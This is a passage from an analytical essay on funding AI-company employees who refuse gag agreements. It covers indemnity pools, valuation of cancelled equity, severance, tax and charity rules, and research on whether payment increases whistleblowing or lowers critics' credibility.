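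The higher price then drives away the members least likely to claim, whose presence keeps the price down. Under the same assumption about proportional changes, an ordinary employee with $1.35 million in wealth would be willing to pay only about $6,800 for this cover. Once such people drop out, the remaining members each have a 10 per cent chance of claiming, and the price reaches $30,000. The pool is then an expensive way for people who have already decided to leave their jobs to prepay part of their own losses.

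Donors could hold the price at $6,000 by paying the other $12,000 for each of the 200 members. The pool would cost less if it enrolled people when they start work, before they know whether they will want to leave, and let those who decline join later only after a long wait. Employers are unlikely to advertise the pool, so it would have to reach new staff through professional associations or colleagues who are already members.

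## Repaying lost equity and rewarding refusal

Donors who do not want the open-ended liability of an indemnity pool can pay after a worker has refused a gag agreement, when they know who refused and roughly how much the worker lost. They can give a replacement grant, which rises with the loss, or a reward grant, which pays for the refusal itself.

Replacement grants favour senior staff and early joiners, who hold the most equity. A recent graduate with few units gets very little, though refusing may have taken as much courage. People who refused and then kept their equity, as Kokotajlo did, get nothing. A reward grant can go to everyone who refuses, but a sum small enough to give to all of them will make little difference to someone who has lost $2 million. Donors also have to decide whether to reward a person who had nothing to lose by refusing.

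### Valuing a claim

Suppose a researcher with 20,000 vested units leaves a private AI company and refuses to sign a gag agreement, and the company cancels the units. The fund can take the number of units from the researcher's equity statement and the price from the latest tender offer. If buyers paid $100 a unit, the holding was worth $2 million.

The company's total valuation is a poor substitute for the unit price, because new investors' cash raises the valuation without making an existing unit worth more. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70 per cent in ten months, from $500 billion in a staff share sale that Fortune (2025) reported in October to $852 billion in August 2026, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. New cash could account for part of that rise. When the company is the only buyer, as OpenAI was in the August sale, a fund should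 check the sale price against the price in the last funding round. In this case the two roughly matched.

The fund should deduct for the chance that an ordinary former employee would never have managed to sell. If that chance was 20 per cent, the claim falls to $1.6 million. The fund has to use an ordinary leaver's chances because the company may have planned to shut this researcher out of its tender offers, and that retaliation would otherwise reduce the claim. The fund should not also deduct for the risk that the company fails, because investors' prices already reflect it.

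The researcher would also have owed tax on a sale. At 35 per cent, a $1.6 million sale would have left $1.04 million after tax, which is the amount the fund has to replace.

The valuation date can change what the fund owes more than any of these deductions. If the unit price rises fivefold after the researcher leaves, the $2 million holding would have been worth $10 million before deductions. A fund that promised to pay the later value would owe more as the company's unit price rose, even if its donors' cash had not grown. Ten such claims would cost $100 million instead of $20 million.

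The fund could protect itself by buying $2 million of the company's shares on the day the researcher leaves, since those would also rise to $10 million. It could do this with Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, but not with a private company that controls who may own its shares. This arrangement would also leave a critic of the company with a personal interest in its share price.

Valuing the claim at departure avoids these problems, and it is fair to the worker if the fund pays promptly, because the market price on that day already reflects the chance of a fivefold rise. A worker who wants to keep that chance can use the grant to buy shares if the company has listed. However, the fund could pay $2 million for units that later fall to $400,000. Paying the lower of the two values would prevent this, but the worker would then lose from any fall in the price without gaining from any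 rise.

Using the departure date also means the fund doesn't have to guess when each worker would have sold. Insiders disagree about when to sell. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, holders sold less than the $10 billion-plus that the company allowed, which might show their confidence in its future, according to Fortune. Roytburg reported that in July 2026 Ho advised his former colleagues to sell whenever they could, because he thought it "somewhat implausible" that the valuation would double after a listing.

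Even for a listed company, the share price on a single day can be misleading. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and ended that week at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A holding of 20,000 shares was worth $2.23 million at the opening and $1.77 million at the end of the week. Averaging the price over the 30 trading days before the worker leaves would give a steadier figure.

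### Fixed sums, capped shares and instalments

Few funds could repay seven-figure losses in full, so most will need a formula that pays less. The table compares a fixed sum of $200,000 with a grant of half the loss up to $400,000.

| Worker's loss | Fixed sum | Half the loss, capped |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $400,000 |
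| Total cost to the fund | $600,000 | $825,000 |

The fixed sum needs no valuation, so the fund can pay it within days and nobody can dispute the price of a unit. The junior worker gets four times what they lost, so the payment is largely a reward grant. The worker with $10 million gets 2 per cent of their loss, so they have little reason to take the fund into account.

The capped share does more for the worker with $1 million but leaves the junior worker, who may have the least savings, $25,000 short. The fund could close that gap by paying the first $50,000 of every loss in full, and half of the rest up to the same cap. This would raise the total for these three workers by only $25,000.

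A fund can pay either grant in instalments. A fund that owes $400,000 might pay $80,000 a year for five years and stop if the company gives the equity back. If OpenAI's retreat of May 2024 had come after a first such payment, the donors would have spent $80,000 instead of $400,000. But a worker who depends on next year's payment may avoid saying anything that would embarrass the donors. The agreement should therefore let the fund stop only if the worker recovers the equity or lied in the application. The fund should also set aside the whole $400,000 at the start, so that the worker doesn't have to trust that the fund will still exist in year five.

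### Severance, unvested equity and lost earnings

Some workers who refuse a gag agreement lose severance pay rather than equity. Sophie Zhang, a junior data scientist at Facebook, found that political actors were using fake accounts to distort public debate and elections. She says the company was slow to act on many of the cases she reported. Facebook fired her in 2020 and offered her $64,000 in severance if she signed a non-disparagement agreement, which she refused to do. Fox Business' *Facebook whistleblower turned down $64G severance package* took the figure from her interview with *MIT Technology Review*. Whistleblower Network News also quotes it from the memo of nearly 8,000 words that she wrote on leaving. She explained there that refusing had "allowed her to speak out internally".

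A replacement grant for Zhang would have cost $64,000, and the $2 million at which TIME valued Kokotajlo's equity would cover 31 such grants. A fund meant to free people to criticise AI companies has good reason to cover severance, even though Facebook did not owe Zhang the money. The company's offer gave her a financial reason to stay silent, as a threat to equity does, and a person who has just lost a job may need $64,000 more urgently than an employed researcher needs units that nobody can sell.

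A fund that replaces refused severance needs a strict limit, because the company decides how much to offer. Meta says it paid Wynn-Williams $780,000, about 12 times what the company, then called Facebook, had offered Zhang. If the fund matched any severance a worker refused, a company could offer a troublesome researcher $1 million, and the fund's donors would have to pay it if the researcher refused. The fund could cap its payment at the company's usual severance for the job, or at six months' salary if there is no usual amount. It should also ask whether the worker offered to sign a release of legal claims without a gag clause, because a worker who refused even that may have lost the severance for reasons unrelated to a gag.

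A fund that covers unvested equity needs a cutoff, and could pay only for the time worked since the last vesting date. Suppose a company promises $2.4 million over four years, with the first $300,000 vesting after six months. Somebody who resigns after four months, as Coxon did at Anthropic, has worked two thirds of the first vesting period and could claim $200,000. Mills pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably vested their stock. They would get little under this rule, whereas a fund that repaid all unvested equity might owe each of them millions.

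Lost future earnings can be a worker's largest loss. Dawn Wooten, a nurse, reported medical misconduct at an immigration detention centre in Georgia where she worked. Her employer moved her to an on-call post and never called her. She then applied unsuccessfully for hundreds of nursing jobs during a national staff shortage, according to the Government Accountability Project (2024), a charity that supports whistleblowers. AI researchers are more likely to find work, but often at lower pay. Someone who leaves a $400,000 job for a $150,000 post at a charity gives up $2.5 million over ten years.

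A fund cannot tell how much of that gap comes from retaliation and how much from a career change the worker wanted anyway. Public criticism is also more likely to deter the next employer than a quiet refusal to sign is. A reasonable rule would cover part of a worker's former salary for up to a year, but only while they can show they are looking for comparable work.

### Whistleblower prizes

Several organisations already pay people after they have spoken out. Since 2004, the Ridenhour Prizes, named after the Vietnam veteran who exposed the My Lai massacre, have honoured people who tell the truth in the public interest. Each prize carries $10,000. Government Accountability Project's *The Courageous Winners of the 20th Ridenhour Prizes* (2024) explains that the prizes include money because "this kind of courage comes with great risk".

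Of the four Ridenhour Prizes, only the one for truth-telling is specifically open to corporate and government whistleblowers, and journalists and organisations are also eligible for it. The others are for a book, a documentary film and a lifetime of public courage. *The Prizes* lists Edward Snowden among the truth-telling winners, along with Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on safety policy at Twitter. The list ends in 2024, when Wooten won. If she earned $70,000 a year as a nurse, the prize equalled about seven weeks of her pay.

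Blueprint for Free Speech, a charity that campaigns for whistleblower protection, gives prizes for bravery, integrity and positive impact on the public interest. According to its *About the Prizes*, staff research cases and take recommendations from journalists, academics, lawyers and victims of wrongdoing, and a panel of judges chooses the winners. Whistleblower Network News reported that 11 winners, one of whom had challenged Tesla over its self-driving technology, shared £25,000 in one year, or about £2,270 each if split equally. *Meet the Winners of the 2025 Blueprint Whistleblowing Prizes* lists Wynn-Williams as the winner for Asia and the Pacific. A prize of about £2,270 would cover a small part of the $50,000 that Meta demands for a single violation of her severance agreement.

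The Ellsberg Whistleblower Award, presented in Berlin, is worth €10,000, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *International Ellsberg Whistleblower Award 2026*. People can nominate themselves or others. The rules in the award's *Nominate* require a disclosure of confidential information from the person's own workplace, made mainly for altruistic reasons, and the jury must be able to verify how it happened. Those terms exclude a worker who refuses a gag agreement and reveals nothing secret. The rule that receiving the award must be in the whistleblower's interest is worth copying, because publicity or money can do harm, for instance by causing a British worker to lose legal protection.

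These prizes are too small to replace lost equity, and their judges may overlook people whom the press has overlooked. *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*, for example, published long articles about Zhang in 2021, but the Senate did not invite her to a special hearing on Facebook. High-profile television programmes did not ask to interview her until people complained that another Facebook whistleblower, Frances Haugen, had received far more attention. The Conversationalist (2021) described this disparity and added that Facebook had pressed Zhang's web host to delete her site. A reward fund can reduce the problem by inviting applications and judging what a person refused, regardless of how many people heard about it.

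### The Solidarity Fund

The closest precedent for a reward grant is the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which supports workers who organise for better conditions. The labour charity Coworker.org created it with Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee, and it was one of at least three funds for technology activists to appear within two years (Fortune, 2022). Every recipient gets $2,500, whatever they earned or lost. One told Fortune that the money let him travel across the city to speak at more rallies.

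The rules in Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* are simple enough for an AI fund to adapt. Applicants to the fund's technology programme must work, or have worked, for a technology company, directly or through a contractor. They answer four questions in up to 50 words each and can attach evidence of their activism. Staff check eligibility, then a committee of workers assesses the application. Applicants who get through have a short telephone interview. The process takes about four weeks, plus the time to arrange the call. The fund asks for nothing in return and lets recipients choose how to spend the money.

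A researcher who acts alone in refusing a gag agreement would probably not qualify, because the fund requires people to act with their co-workers. An AI fund would have to replace that requirement with proof of the refusal, such as the unsigned agreement and the company's reply. It could keep the worker committee, whose members can judge whether an account of the workplace is plausible, as long as no member decides on a close colleague's application.

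The Solidarity Fund also shows that such a scheme can start with little money but run out quickly. It paid about $130,000 in its first round of 50 stipends in 2021 and has supported more than 300 workers, according to Coworker Solidarity Fund. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Coworker Solidarity Fund* show that its assets fell from $1.15 million in 2022 to $293,386 in 2024. That would pay for 117 stipends, but only 15 per cent of one $2 million equity loss. The technology programme now closes between rounds and reopens when donations cover at least five stipends, or $12,500.

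### Gift, prize or income

American tax law can nearly double the cost of a replacement grant. Recipients owe no income tax on a gift, but they normally do on a prize or other income. The researcher in the valuation example lost $1.04 million after tax. A gift of $1.04 million would make up that loss, but if the researcher had to pay 45 per cent of the grant in federal and California income tax, the fund would have to give $1.89 million.

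In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), the Supreme Court said that a gift comes from "detached and disinterested generosity" or from feelings such as affection, respect or admiration. Money collected from private donors who admire someone's refusal could meet that test. Any donor who gives one person more than $19,000 in 2026 must file a gift tax return, though very few will owe tax, because the lifetime exemption is $15 million.

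A fund with published terms has a weaker case for calling its payments gifts. If it tells workers that it will pay anyone who refuses a gag agreement, the payment looks like part of a bargain. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has treated charities' payments to people in need as gifts, but a researcher with a large salary and $1 million in savings is not in need. Paying reliably makes a fund more useful to a worker deciding whether to sign, but it also makes the fund's grants harder to call gifts.

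Workers would generally owe tax on the payment even if the fund called it a prize. Since a 1986 reform, prizes for public achievement have generally been taxable unless the winner passes the money straight to a charity or a government body. The Solidarity Fund treats its stipends as taxable income and reports them to the IRS. Other funds should assume their payments are taxable too unless a tax lawyer advises otherwise, and should tell workers whether the amounts they quote are before or after tax.

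### What a charity can pay to one person

Donors can deduct gifts to a charity organised under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but such a charity has to serve the public and may benefit private individuals only incidentally. It can pay individuals if the payments advance its purpose and it keeps records of how it chose them. It could easily defend a $20,000 grant for a lawyer and living costs, but would find it much harder to explain how giving $2 million to somebody who is already wealthy benefits the public. The IRS can revoke the tax exemption of a charity that breaks these rules.

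The charity also has to help an open-ended group of people. Donors could not have deducted gifts to the collection simeon_c had in mind for Kokotajlo alone, but they could deduct gifts to a charity that chose among all AI workers who refuse gag agreements. The rules are strictest for a charity's own founders and directors, so AI workers who set one up should assume they can never claim from it.

Large payments to individuals are possible if the public purpose is clear. Each year, the Heising-Simons Foundation gives two freelance journalists $100,000 each, with no restrictions on how they spend it. Ten journalism leaders choose the winners from confidential nominations, without the candidates' knowledge. Private foundations normally need the IRS to approve their selection process before they pay individuals for study, travel or a particular project. The IRS has been more lenient about unrestricted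 awards for past achievement, which favours a reward with no conditions on what the worker does next. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts through which many technology investors give, cannot pay individuals without a tax penalty, so they would have to give to a charity that makes the grants.

The Solidarity Fund avoided some of these limits by organising under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare groups. Such a group can choose its activities more freely, but it still has to serve the community rather than a few private people. Its donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. For a donor who would have saved 35 cents in tax on each dollar, a $2 million grant therefore costs $700,000 more.

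### Whether repayment subsidises the company

When donors replace cancelled equity, the company's other owners keep the value of that equity and the donors bear the loss. A commenter on simeon_c's proposal raised this objection in 2024 and suggested paying for a lawsuit instead, which would not financially reward OpenAI for bad behaviour. A court ruling would also protect former employees who had never heard of the fund. Someone who replied agreed that a legal defence was a slightly better use of money but guessed that both were worth funding.

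Supporters of repayment can answer that the threat of losing equity works only on people who expect to bear the loss. If every departing worker knew that donors would repay all of it, cancelling equity would not keep anyone quiet, and it would bring the company bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. The company would have good reason to drop the clause, and the fund might seldom have to pay.

The amounts weaken both arguments. A holding of $2 million is less than one part in 400,000 of a company worth $852 billion. The company therefore does not cancel equity for the money, and repayment gives it no real incentive to cancel more. But it could keep cancelling at almost no cost until the fund was empty. Repaying twenty such holdings would take $40 million. A fund that capped its grants at $400,000 would last longer, but a worker with $2 million at stake would still lose $1.6 million, so the threat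 would keep most of its force.

Repayment can plausibly make the threat ineffective when losses are small. A hundred severance offers like Zhang's would cost $6.4 million, which one rich donor could promise and pay. For large equity holdings, donors would need to commit tens of millions of dollars before any company took the promise seriously.

A fund can meet part of the objection by paying the worker an advance on the legal claim. For example, it might lend a researcher $400,000, repayable only from equity or damages that the company later hands over. If the researcher wins, the donors get their money back and the company keeps nothing. If the claim fails, the fund forgives the loan, and the researcher may owe tax on it. In the earlier San Francisco example, where the company had a 13 per cent chance of upholding the cancellation, the fund would expect to lose $52,000 on each loan, plus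 legal fees. Under the strictest version of that contract, the company's chance rose to 71 per cent, which would raise the expected loss to $284,000. With so high a chance of loss, the IRS might decide that the payment was never a genuine loan and tax it from the start.

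## Does money change whether people speak?

Compensating someone who would have refused a gag agreement anyway makes up for their loss, but it doesn't increase the number of people free to speak. Donors who want more AI workers to be able to criticise their employers need to know how many would sign if the fund didn't exist but refuse if it did.

### A model of the decision

A worker refuses a gag agreement when they value being free to speak more than their expected loss minus the fund's expected repayment. If V is that value in dollars, L the equity at stake, p the chance of losing it and r the share of an actual loss that the fund repays, the condition is V > pL(1 − r).

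A worker who has a 50 per cent chance of losing $2 million in equity by refusing a gag agreement faces an expected loss of $1 million. A fund that covers 40 per cent of any actual loss cuts the expected loss to $600,000. The fund therefore changes the decision only for workers who value their freedom to speak at between $600,000 and $1 million. Someone who values it at $1.5 million would refuse even without the fund, but the fund still has to pay them if the company takes the equity.

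The worker acts on their own estimates of these numbers, which may be wrong. If the worker thinks the fund has only an even chance of keeping its promise, the expected cost of refusing rises from $600,000 to $800,000. Many workers may also overestimate p. If a lawyer told the worker that p was only 13 per cent, as in the San Francisco example, the expected loss on $2 million would be $260,000, so a short legal consultation could reduce the loss the worker expects by more than 40 per cent cover would.

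The formula also assumes that losing a dollar hurts everyone equally. The table drops that assumption for two of the workers and instead assumes, as in the pricing of an indemnity pool, that they care about proportional changes in wealth. It shows how much each worker would pay to avoid the risk.

| Worker with $2 million of equity at risk | No fund | 40 per cent cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the average outcome | $1 million | $600,000 |
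| Has $350,000 in other savings | $1.44 million | $710,000 |
| Has $5 million in other savings | $1.08 million | $630,000 |

The cover costs the fund $400,000 on average in every row, but it is worth about $730,000 to the worker with few other savings. A fund therefore has the most influence over people who have valuable equity but little cash. Staff who have already sold equity in a tender offer need the cover less.

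Money could also lower V, because a worker who would refuse on principle may value refusing less once somebody offers to pay for it. If V falls by more than the repayment is worth, the fund reduces the number of refusals.

### Cushioning the loss of a job

Unemployment benefits resemble an indemnity pool because workers can find out before they speak roughly how much they would receive if they were fired. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether large increases in these benefits led more employees to report safety problems, by counting complaints to the safety regulator from workers at individual workplaces. Complaints rose after benefits increased, and so did the violations inspectors found and the penalties they imposed. The effects were concentrated in firms with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation is more likely.

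An earlier draft, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 per cent. The draft also ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had caused more misconduct for workers to report.

This is good evidence that some people stay silent because they can't afford to speak. It also suggests that money is only part of the reason, since removing the whole risk of job loss would less than double the number of complaints. If the response were proportional, covering 40 per cent of the loss would raise complaints by about 15 per cent. At a company where five workers a year would refuse a gag agreement without help, the same increase would mean 5.7 refusals. At $400,000 per refusal, the fund would expect to pay $2.3 million a year for less than one additional refusal.

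AI workers might respond more strongly than this, because the equity they could lose is worth many years of an ordinary wage. They might respond less strongly, because critics who speak publicly give up the privacy that a complaint to a regulator can offer. The 15 per cent figure is a rough guide to what a partial promise might achieve, and donors shouldn't rely on it when budgeting.

Research on sexual harassment suggests that compensating people who refuse gag agreements would produce more critics, with somewhat weaker criticisms on average. When people stand to lose more by speaking, those with weaker cases drop out first, so the remaining complaints are stronger on average. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* looked for this pattern in charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. For each percentage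 point rise in unemployment, the share of charges that the agency found to have merit rose by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. Still, the rise in violations after benefit increases shows that many of the additional complaints can be sound.

Legal protection can have large effects without any payment. Several American states barred employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14 per cent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to the spread of this protection. Protecting injury claims may have mattered more than protecting whistleblowing, and the study measures accidents rather than whether workers spoke up.

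Workers also have to know that help exists. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of official whistleblowing programmes, and that some who know of them doubt that the regulator will investigate. Similarly, a fund can influence only those departing workers who have heard of it before they must sign.

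### Narrowing gag agreements by law

In 2019 and 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois brought in laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) uses these laws to test how partly weakening gags affects what workers write on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers from one to five stars. The paper counts non-disparagement terms as part of these agreements because employers often combine the two.

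Sockin and colleagues compared industries within each state, because the three states had passed other workplace laws at the same time and a simple comparison with other states would have been misleading. In a survey of 33,000 workers, the share bound by such agreements ranged from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional and technical services. The researchers measured how much further ratings fell in the industries that used the agreements most than in other industries, then subtracted the same difference in states without the new laws.

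The main analysis covered about 3.65 million reviews. Ratings fell by an estimated 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had signed such an agreement. On average, about 60 per cent of workers had signed one, so the average fall was 0.16 stars, or 4.7 per cent of the mean rating of 3.48. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more in the section on an employer's drawbacks but no more in the section on its merits. They were also about 20 per cent less likely to hide details such as their job title.

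A later version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 with similar results. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6 per cent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Ratings fell mainly among employers that already had low ratings, which suggests that the agreements had been hiding real problems.

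A worker who posts an anonymous review on Glassdoor takes a smaller risk than a researcher who criticises OpenAI by name, though more than 100 employers have sued the site to learn who wrote reviews. The laws also covered only unlawful conduct, whereas an AI worker may want to say that a lawful product is dangerous. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20 to 30 per cent of the effects to news coverage of the agreements, so workers may have been responding partly to publicity rather than to the laws.

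Press coverage is closer to what an AI critic hopes to achieve. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) used the same three laws to study business news from 2018 to 2021. After the laws took effect, companies based in the three states received more coverage than others, particularly about legal issues, crime and corporate responsibility. The additional coverage was more negative, and share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles, which suggests those articles contained new information for investors.

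Companies had an average of only 0.015 more articles each per quarter citing employees or unnamed sources, or about one more every 17 years. Some of the unnamed sources may not have been employees. But the rise in non-financial news came entirely from companies that the press already followed closely, and the press also follows the leading AI companies closely.

Other recent work suggests that laws narrowing non-disclosure agreements also affected working conditions and hiring. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found that whistleblowers prompted more safety inspections in states that had narrowed the agreements, and that injuries then fell at the inspected sites. Injuries rose at the same companies' sites in other states, so some of the danger may have moved there. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in an early draft of *Non-Disclosure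 Agreement and the Market for Talent* that working conditions improved after such laws and that employers filled vacancies faster.

These studies suggest that gag agreements suppress true and useful criticism. They are weaker evidence that compensation leads people to speak, since nobody paid these workers. The laws also limited gag agreements for many people at once, including Californians who had already signed, whereas a fund has to persuade people one at a time not to sign.

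### Government awards

The United States has paid for information on a large scale for decades. Under the False Claims Act, a worker who knows that a company has defrauded the government can file a lawsuit on the government's behalf. The court keeps the suit secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to take it over. The worker normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered if the department takes over the suit, and 25 to 30 per cent if it declines and the worker wins alone.

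A worker who sends the SEC a tip can claim 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the agency collects, provided that it imposes more than $1 million. If it collects $10 million, the worker can receive $1 million to $3 million. The worker's own loss doesn't affect the percentage range. A researcher who gives up $2 million of equity to argue that a lawful safety plan is inadequate would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

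Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that money and access to information made people more likely to expose a fraud. Reputation was a weak motive except for journalists working on big cases, so prizes that offer whistleblowers mainly recognition may have little effect.

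"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" drew its evidence on money largely from comparing industries. Health care companies sell a great deal to the government, so their employees can often claim an award under the False Claims Act. In the version published in 2010, employees had exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent elsewhere. The gap is large, but health care differs from other industries in many ways, and the whole sample included only 17 employee whistleblowers.

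*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses better data, covering more than 5,000 lawsuits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain in some parts of the country but not in others. Federal appeals courts assign cases to judges at random, so the timing of these decisions probably had little to do with the amount of local fraud.

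Courts in the affected areas received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The extra money doesn't seem to have attracted mainly baseless claims, because the government investigated for longer and a larger share of cases settled. Workers were also no less likely to tell their employer first. In a 2019 version of the paper, however, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos reported that only 30 per cent of all the cases settled, and worried that awards might be encouraging many weak claims. Both findings can be true, because many claims may fail under any award scheme and raising the award needn't make the average claim worse.

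The same study is the best source on what happens to people who speak. Whistleblowers said they were fired in more than a third of cases and faced no retaliation in only 21 per cent. Over the following ten years, they earned about $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, while the expected award was about $140,000. On those figures, the award would cover more than 20 years of lost income.

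That offers little reassurance to an AI researcher. Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so someone who lost $2 million of equity and stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. An expected award of $140,000 would also cover only 7 per cent of that loss.

Awards may prevent wrongdoing as well as expose it. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* describes research by Berger and Lee on state award laws and the later federal scheme. They used the F-score, which estimates the chance of fraud from a company's accounts. At companies that no state law had covered, the score fell by up to 22 per cent once the federal scheme began. Similarly, if a fund led companies to drop their forfeiture clauses, the number of workers who refused gag agreements would understate its effect.

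### When payment discourages people

Economists and psychologists have long suspected that payment can weaken a moral motive, an effect they call crowding out. Feldman and Lobel tested this in *The incentives matrix* (2010) by surveying more than 2,000 employees. The surveys described illegal conduct at work and varied whether the law rewarded people for reporting it, protected those who reported, required them to report or punished them for staying silent. Rewards helped most when people did not find the conduct very offensive. When people already felt a strong duty to report, a reward could be unnecessary or put them off.

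That is a warning for this kind of fund, because people who give up equity to speak about a catastrophe presumably feel a strong duty to speak. But Feldman and Lobel asked people what they would do in an imagined case, and people with none of their own money at stake can easily say that money would not matter.

In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin studied real decisions by employees of the Afghan education ministry, who could confidentially report absent colleagues. He offered some of them money for reporting an absence. He also told some that absentees might be punished, and promised others that the government would never see their reports. The table gives the share who reported a colleague.

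| What employees learned | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Reports could lead to penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Reports would not reach the government | 6% | 12% |

Fiorin found that payment doubled reporting when a report couldn't harm anyone, but cut reporting by a third when it could, and concluded that people were averse to being paid for hurting others. Critics of an AI company don't usually accuse a particular colleague, so their aversion should be weaker. But it may not disappear, because damaging criticism can lower the value of equity that former colleagues still hold.

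Payment can also discourage people who don't qualify for it from speaking. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports an experiment in which financial incentives made people less likely to report fraud in certain contexts. A minimum size for rewarded cases, such as the SEC's $1 million, may lead people to think that smaller cases don't matter. If a fund paid only for equity losses above $50,000, a junior employee might similarly conclude that their refusal didn't matter much.

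Other experiments are more favourable. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, laboratory participants decided whether to expose lawbreaking that benefited a firm at the public's expense. Rewards made them significantly more likely to do so, without substantially weakening the motives that came from expecting praise or blame. Public judgement by itself encouraged whistleblowing when the public understood the harm and discouraged it when the public did not. Explaining to the public why a gag agreement matters could therefore help the people who refuse it, at very little cost.

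Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found in another laboratory experiment that rewards, fines for staying silent and simple commands all increased reporting. Fines had the largest effect, but a private fund can't impose them. People harmed by the misconduct were also more likely to report it than people who profited from it. An AI company employee with $2 million of equity profits from nearly everything that raises the company's value, so the equity can discourage criticism even without a forfeiture clause.

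The conflicting results probably depend on what people think the money is for. All these experiments offered a reward, which leaves the whistleblower better off than someone who stays silent. A replacement grant only reduces a loss, and a person who receives $800,000 after losing $2 million is unlikely to feel that they sold their principles. Crowding out is therefore a more serious objection to reward grants than to replacement grants, especially if the worker had little equity to lose.

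Donors who prefer reward grants could let each recipient either take the money or name a charity to receive it. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, increased the likelihood of whistleblowing and motivated people at least as much as cash did. Naming a charity might also spare the recipient income tax on the prize. This option would suit a wealthy researcher, but not one who needs the money for living expenses.

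### Unfounded accusations

Protecting people from loss can encourage false reports. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) studied this problem in a laboratory game with employers who could break the law, employees who could report them and prosecutors who decided whether to investigate. An unproductive employee could make a false report to gain protection from dismissal. When the rules protected anyone who claimed to believe their report, both true and false reports increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, and employers had less reason to obey the law. Stricter rules that required supporting facts reduced these problems.

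A later version, *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), again found that protection increased reporting, but detection and deterrence did not improve as the theory predicted. False claims and less informative reports did not fully explain this. More speech therefore does not necessarily produce more accountability, and a fund that counts only how many people refused may overestimate its success.

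The risk of invented accusations depends on what triggers a payment. A grant for refusing to sign gives the worker no reason to make one up, since the worker only has to show the fund the unsigned agreement and the cancelled equity. A reward for speaking out does give the worker a reason, particularly if more alarming claims attract more money. The fund needs rules to guard against this. The award schemes already have one, because they pay only after the government has collected money.

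### Whether people believe a paid critic

When someone gives up equity to criticise a company, as Coxon did, the sacrifice is evidence that they are sincere. Repayment makes the sacrifice smaller, which weakens that evidence.

A made-up example shows how much a fund might reduce the credibility of people who speak out. Of 100 people leaving a company, 50 have a serious warning to give and 50 have only a personal grievance.

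| Help from the fund | Serious critics who refuse | Aggrieved critics who refuse | Share of critics who are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Part of the loss | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| All of the loss and a large reward | 45 | 40 | 53% |

Partial repayment adds ten serious critics and only slightly weakens the average listener's trust. The generous scheme adds another 15, but a listener who knows nothing else about the speaker should believe them little more than half the time. The real numbers are unknown, but a fund that leaves workers bearing a visible part of their loss preserves much of the evidence that they are sincere.

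Research on paid experts confirms that listeners discount what people say for money. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors disliked and disbelieved expert witnesses who received high fees and testified often. The source of the money also matters. In a 2012 experiment by Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded its trial as when the government had, however rigorous the trial was. An AI researcher who took money from a rival company could expect similar distrust.

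These experts were paid for giving evidence, whereas a fund can pay workers for refusing a gag agreement whatever they say later, so a recipient who went on to praise the company would keep the grant. This answers the charge that donors bought the criticism, although donors may still hope for criticism, and the fund's critics will point that out. The charge is much harder to answer when people hide the payments, as Bohorquez learned after denying that Ackman was paying him.

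Payment also matters less when listeners can check the claim. Haugen brought thousands of Facebook's own documents to Congress and the press, so her account didn't depend on trust in her motives. A worker who keeps to a confidentiality agreement has no such documents to show. Listeners can check public facts the worker cites, but they have to take the worker's word that colleagues are frightened or that managers ignore warnings. They are more likely to believe someone who gives a name. According to the Upjohn Institute, job seekers find reviews more credible when the writer is less anonymous. A fund that makes people confident enough to speak under their own names could therefore restore some of the trust they lose by taking its payments.

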